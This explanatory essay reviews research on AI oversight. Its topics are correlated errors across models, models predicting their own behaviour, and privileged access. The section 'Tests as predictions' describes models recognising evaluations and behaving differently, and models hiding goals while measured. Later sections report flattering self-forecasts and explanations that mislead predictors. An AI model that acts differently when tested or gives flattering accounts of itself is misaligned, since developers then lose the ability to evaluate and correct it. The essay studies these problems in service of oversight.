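An observer who can't examine a model directly may be able to use another model as a guide. How well this works depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes are more similar when the models are more capable.

Counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree on all the questions that both get right. Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance:

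similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90 per cent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 81 per cent of the time, and they would pick the same wrong answer 0.3 per cent of the time, so they would agree on about 81 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 89 per cent, their similarity is about 0.4. Two models that are right only half the time would agree by chance on 33 per cent of questions, and would need to agree on 60 per cent to have the same similarity. (The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.)

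Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two collections of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models in the same band from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions didn't explain much of the trend. Mistakes in the benchmarks might explain some of it, since good models would tend to agree with one another wherever the official answer was wrong.

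*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If each had picked at random from three wrong options, the figure would have been 33 per cent.

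These results are compatible with the finding that larger models' errors on hard questions are less consistent, because Hägele and colleagues compared repeated attempts by one model, while Goel and colleagues compared different models. Two models could both choose almost at random between the same two answers on any given attempt. Someone who had studied one of them would know which questions the other was likely to get wrong on some attempts and which wrong answer to expect, but not whether it would give that answer on a particular attempt.

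Combining several attempts by one model removes much of its variance but none of its bias. Combining different models removes bias only if their biases differ. In the Colombian study, a majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

A model that makes the same mistakes as another is good at predicting that model's answers but bad at judging whether they are right. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' answers without giving them the correct ones. The markers gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67 per cent, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on a multiple-choice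 version of the questions (41 per cent, against 51 per cent for the Llama model).

### Tests as predictions

Developers test a model largely to predict how it will behave in use, and this prediction can fail if the model recognises the test and acts differently because of it. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal the problem, since the model might behave equally well every time. RobertM made a similar point about models that hide their goals, which might look harmless for as long as anyone was measuring them. A more capable model may be able to recognise a test from subtler clues, much as Scriven's general worked out what the spy would predict. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can try to make their tests resemble ordinary use, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*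 (2026) describes an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with the company's own traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

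## Do people and language models predict themselves better than others do?

A developer could ask a model how it would behave instead of testing it. This would be most useful for situations that are too expensive or dangerous to set up. But the answer helps only if the model can predict its own behaviour better than an outsider could. Many people assume they can predict their own behaviour better than others can, and psychologists have tested this assumption.

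### How well people predict themselves

People typically expect to behave more generously than their peers, which could mean that they overrate themselves or underrate everyone else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, found out which by comparing people's predictions about themselves and their peers with what people did.

In one study, students at Cornell University predicted whether they would buy a daffodil at a charity sale a few weeks later. Of these students, 83 per cent expected to buy at least one, but the students thought that only 56 per cent of others would. In the end, 43 per cent did. In another study, students predicted how much of a $5 payment they would give to charity. Their average forecast was $2.44 for themselves and $1.83 for other people. Students who actually had the choice gave an average of $1.53.

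Further experiments suggested that people predict others better than themselves partly because, when predicting somebody else, they take account of how most people behave, but they don't do this when predicting themselves.

These averages show that people are too optimistic about themselves, but they don't show whether individuals know how they differ from one another. If all the buyers were among the 83 per cent who expected to buy, everyone who expected not to buy was right, and the forecasts were informative despite being too high.

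*Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008) compared how well students and people who knew them well predicted individual differences in the students' everyday behaviour. The students wore a recorder for four days that captured 30 seconds of sound every twelve and a half minutes. From the recordings, the researchers counted how often each student did things such as talking on the phone or watching television. The students and their friends and family had rated how often the students usually did these things. The ratings from friends and family predicted the recorded behaviour as accurately as the students' own ratings, even though the students had much more evidence, since no friend was with them all day. Often each set of ratings contained information that the other lacked.

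Vazire later proposed that people know themselves best on fairly neutral traits. Generosity is not neutral, so it is one of the harder traits for people to predict in themselves.

### The test of privileged access

A mind has privileged access if it has information about itself that an equally informed outsider lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, but other people have to infer it from your face or what you say.

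A correct self-report is not enough to show privileged access. A language model's temperature setting controls how much chance affects its choice of words. According to Aoki and colleagues, Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then showed that the model was judging by the sentence's style. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, it usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. Another model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well.

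*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found a similar problem in experiments where models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models, so the task did not require access to that activity.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced what is now the standard test of privileged access. It compares two models, A and B:

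1. Researchers record how A answers a large number of prompts.
2. They train A to predict facts about its own answers.
3. They train B on the same record, so that it also learns to predict A.
4. Both models predict A's answers to new kinds of prompt.

If model A predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, it probably has information about itself that is not in the record of its behaviour. A typical question gives the model a list of animals and asks what the second letter of its answer would be if asked to continue the list. Asking about the letter prevents the model from succeeding just by continuing the list. Each model trained on 30,000 examples and had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

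| Target | Correctly predicted by itself | Correctly predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama much less accurately than Llama predicted itself. More training would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy barely improved after 10,000 examples.

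In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had already learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed how it answered other prompts. Although it received no new examples of self-prediction, its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. If it had only memorised facts about its old answers, its forecasts would have matched its old behaviour more often than its new behaviour.

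### Predicting by simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models predict themselves by simulation. When asked for the second letter of its answer, a model may start to work out the answer internally and then pick out that letter. This is like predicting a chess program's move by running a copy of the program. GPT-4o can't use this method to predict Llama as Llama can, because it has no copy of Llama to run.

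Simulation would also explain where the models failed. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the tone of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story or the length of a response. A model produces a review one word at a time, so it probably can't simulate a whole review before it has to reply. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change an answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Its predictions were right 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5 per cent of the time.

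*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may do better on this test because the two models differ in ways unrelated to introspection. Suppose two people study a list of Anna's restaurant orders. The one who shares her tastes will probably predict her next order better, even though neither can read her mind. Similarly, a model may predict itself better than another model does because the other model has different tendencies.

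This objection matters if the question is whether models can observe their own thoughts. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation gives a model privileged access, but argue that it doesn't show that the model represents its own internal states. The objection matters less for prediction, since a forecast is equally useful however the model produces it. The bigger practical limitation, which Binder and colleagues acknowledge, is that anyone who wants to know how a model will answer a prompt can run the prompt.

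### Predicting tendencies

Developers often want to know about a general tendency, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user insists that it is wrong. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether models can predict such tendencies. Their nine evaluations also covered discrimination, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. They tested six smaller models and three frontier models, and ran each frontier model both with and without reasoning, which made twelve in total.

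Each evaluation measures a model's behaviour under many conditions. In the test of abandoning correct answers, for example, each exam subject is a condition, and the model might give in more often about law than about algebra. The researchers scored forecasts by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. A forecast that was the same for every condition also scored 0.

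| Source of the forecast | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model, shown its own record on other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown the same record | +0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| The model, shown the exact questions and asked about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
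| Other models' forecasts of themselves from the exact questions, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | +0.53 |

Plain self-reports were almost useless. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject. Seeing the exact questions helped, but the models did about as well when the researchers asked about AI agents in general instead of the models themselves. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance. Each model's forecasts from the exact questions also matched other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own, with average correlations of +0.25 and +0.27 respectively.

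The +0.53 comes from an observer with a big advantage, because the other models had already been measured under the same conditions. Blandfort and Pawar therefore don't treat it as a score that self-prediction should beat. But it does show that, because capable models make similar mistakes, a developer may learn more about a new model from its rivals' test results than from asking the model itself.

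A test can detect a model's self-knowledge only where that model behaves differently from others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 4 per cent of the reliable variation in accuracy between exam subjects was specific to one model. In tests of whether an agent follows a policy during a long task, the share was as high as 97 per cent, which left much more room for self-knowledge to improve predictions. The models still predicted themselves poorly on these tests, but they were given only the start of each task, so they may have failed because long interactions are hard to forecast.

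The researchers found one weak sign of self-knowledge. After they allowed for the other models' average behaviour, forecasts from the exact questions still had a correlation of +0.12 with the remaining variation in behaviour. This could reflect self-knowledge, or just a reading of the questions that the other models didn't share.

More capable models were not detectably better at predicting themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' plain self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', though the margin of error was too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, models with higher general accuracy tended to give better self-reports, but with so few entries this could easily be chance. Reasoning helped two of the three frontier models forecast from the exact questions. It also improved their forecasts about AI agents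 in general, so it probably made them better at analysing the questions.

### Flattering forecasts

Like Epley and Dunning's students, the models made more favourable forecasts about themselves than about others. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they forecast from a description were on average 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they saw the exact questions, the difference fell to 9 points. On the test of general knowledge, where a high rate is good, they forecast higher scores for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after they had seen the test results, so it needs confirmation, but they had predicted in advance that the self-reports would be too low.

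The wording of the question may explain much of why models' forecasts about themselves are flattering. A model tends to answer "would you do this?" with a policy, such as "I would not", but it estimates a frequency when asked how many AI agents out of a hundred would do it. In a comparison of different wordings, 72 per cent of models' forecasts about themselves were exactly zero, against 49 per cent of their forecasts about AI agents in general. A developer who wants a realistic figure should therefore ask about AI agents in general, which is no less accurate.

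### Predicting the effect of a change

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether models can predict what would make them behave differently. They looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to ordinary requests, then edited the requests to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain some code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

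Thousands of such experiments provided questions with known answers. For each question, a model sees one of its own responses and a proposed edit to the request, then predicts whether the edit would greatly change how often the behaviour occurs.

Karvonen and colleagues then applied the standard test to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on nearly 24,000 examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other model. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All the trained versions matched or nearly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that was given the same conversations but had no special training. The training therefore taught the models something useful, but another model could learn it just as well.

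The researchers also gave the outside predictor, Opus 4.8, three kinds of tool that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. Without any tool, Opus 4.8 rated a true claim about Gemma above a false one 81 per cent of the time, and none of the tools improved this. Their output usually included references to both the edited part of the request and the resulting behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. A predictor may therefore gain little from information about a target's internal activity if it can't work out what that information implies.

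### Do a model's explanations help others predict it?

A model might be bad at stating forecasts but still reveal useful information when it explains a decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar questions. A typical pair describes two patients who differ in one or two respects, such as age, and asks whether each has heart disease. Another model sees the target's answer about one patient and predicts its answer about the other. It does this once with the target's explanation and once without. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

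gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 per cent. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but the leading companies' models showed no clear trend.

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The target's own explanations were more useful in all five families tested, with an advantage ranging from 1.7 points of gain for Gemma 3 to 4.3 points for GPT-5.

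These differences are small. If predictors without an explanation are wrong 30 per cent of the time, an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points means 0.5 to 1.3 more correct predictions per hundred. Explanations from a model that had no other information about the target provided most of the benefit.

Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors into giving the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on and kill four men, and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

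### Why the results conflict

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why their results vary.

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict single answers, while Blandfort and Pawar asked them about general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model can predict the second letter of a short answer by computing the answer and checking the letter, but can't do the same for how often it gives in across hundreds of conversations, because it never computes that rate while answering a single question. One of their experiments supports this. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict single answers, as Binder and colleagues had done, and its accuracy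 on new kinds of question rose from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent. But its self-reports about general tendencies hardly improved, with the average correlation rising from +0.18 to +0.19. The same thing happened with three other models.

The rivals in the experiments by Binder and by Karvonen had studied thousands of examples of the target's behaviour, whereas the rival in the experiment by Mayne and colleagues had only given the same answer as the target to one question. Its explanation presumably reflected its own reasons, which may have differed from the target's. A rival that had studied the target might have closed a gap of a few points, so this result is weaker evidence of privileged access than a win in the standard test would be.

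Most of the models in that experiment also write out private reasoning before they answer, and could draw on it in their explanations. This gives them an advantage over outsiders, but it is more like reading their own notes than introspecting. Gemma 3, which does not produce such reasoning, had the smallest advantage, but it was still statistically significant, so the private reasoning can't account for the whole effect.

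A model's advantage in predicting itself may also depend on how varied the behaviour is. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues did find privileged access in the same two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but on a narrower task, in which the model had to say whether removing a hint from a question would change its answer. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the target and the other model must both first learn the target's general habits, which takes longer when the behaviour is more varied, and that the target's advantage might appear only after that. They add that the effect may simply be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found no advantage with a different pair of models on a similar task.

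Even a model that can detect something about its internal state may not be able to predict its behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which patterns of activity associated with a particular idea, such as text in capital letters, were added to a model's internal processing. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the addition and named the idea about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions. Singh and colleagues suspect that models in such experiments detect only that something is unusual. Four other models they tested often reported tampering when the researchers had only used the prompt to push them towards an idea. In both studies, the models had to report a present state, not forecast what they would do next.

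### Training changes the behaviour being predicted

Training a model on a record of its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, so the record may no longer describe the model that makes the forecasts. Binder and colleagues noticed that the training slightly changed how Llama answered, and they therefore trained GPT-4o to predict the changed version of Llama.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict how often they would answer yes to various kinds of question, then tested their behaviour again. From the forecasts they calculated how much more readily a model endorses a behaviour when that means answering yes than when it means answering no. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour but 0.85 with its new behaviour, so it had partly learned to predict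 how it behaved before the training. The training hardly changed Gemma 4 31B's behaviour, and its forecasts matched its old and new behaviour about equally well.

Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, and the evidence about its forecasts is confusing. The paper describes them as partly fitting the model's old behaviour, but their reported correlation with its new behaviour is higher (0.93, against 0.74 with the old).

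A developer could look for a self-description that stays accurate once the model has learned it, much as the swimming club found its fixed point. The developer would record the model's new behaviour, train the model on that record and repeat the process. Each round requires new measurements, though, and the behaviour may never settle.

Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. On the test of discrimination, the correlation between Llama 3.3's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22 after it was trained on its own record. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because the training had made Llama more typical. At most 0.09 of the improvement in self-reports therefore reflects better self-knowledge.

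Karvonen and colleagues tried to keep training from changing the model's behaviour. While Qwen3-8B was learning to predict the effects of edits, they penalised it for departing from its original responses to ordinary requests. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, but its forecasts were no more accurate than before. In that experiment, at least, the changes caused by training did not explain why the model failed to predict itself better.
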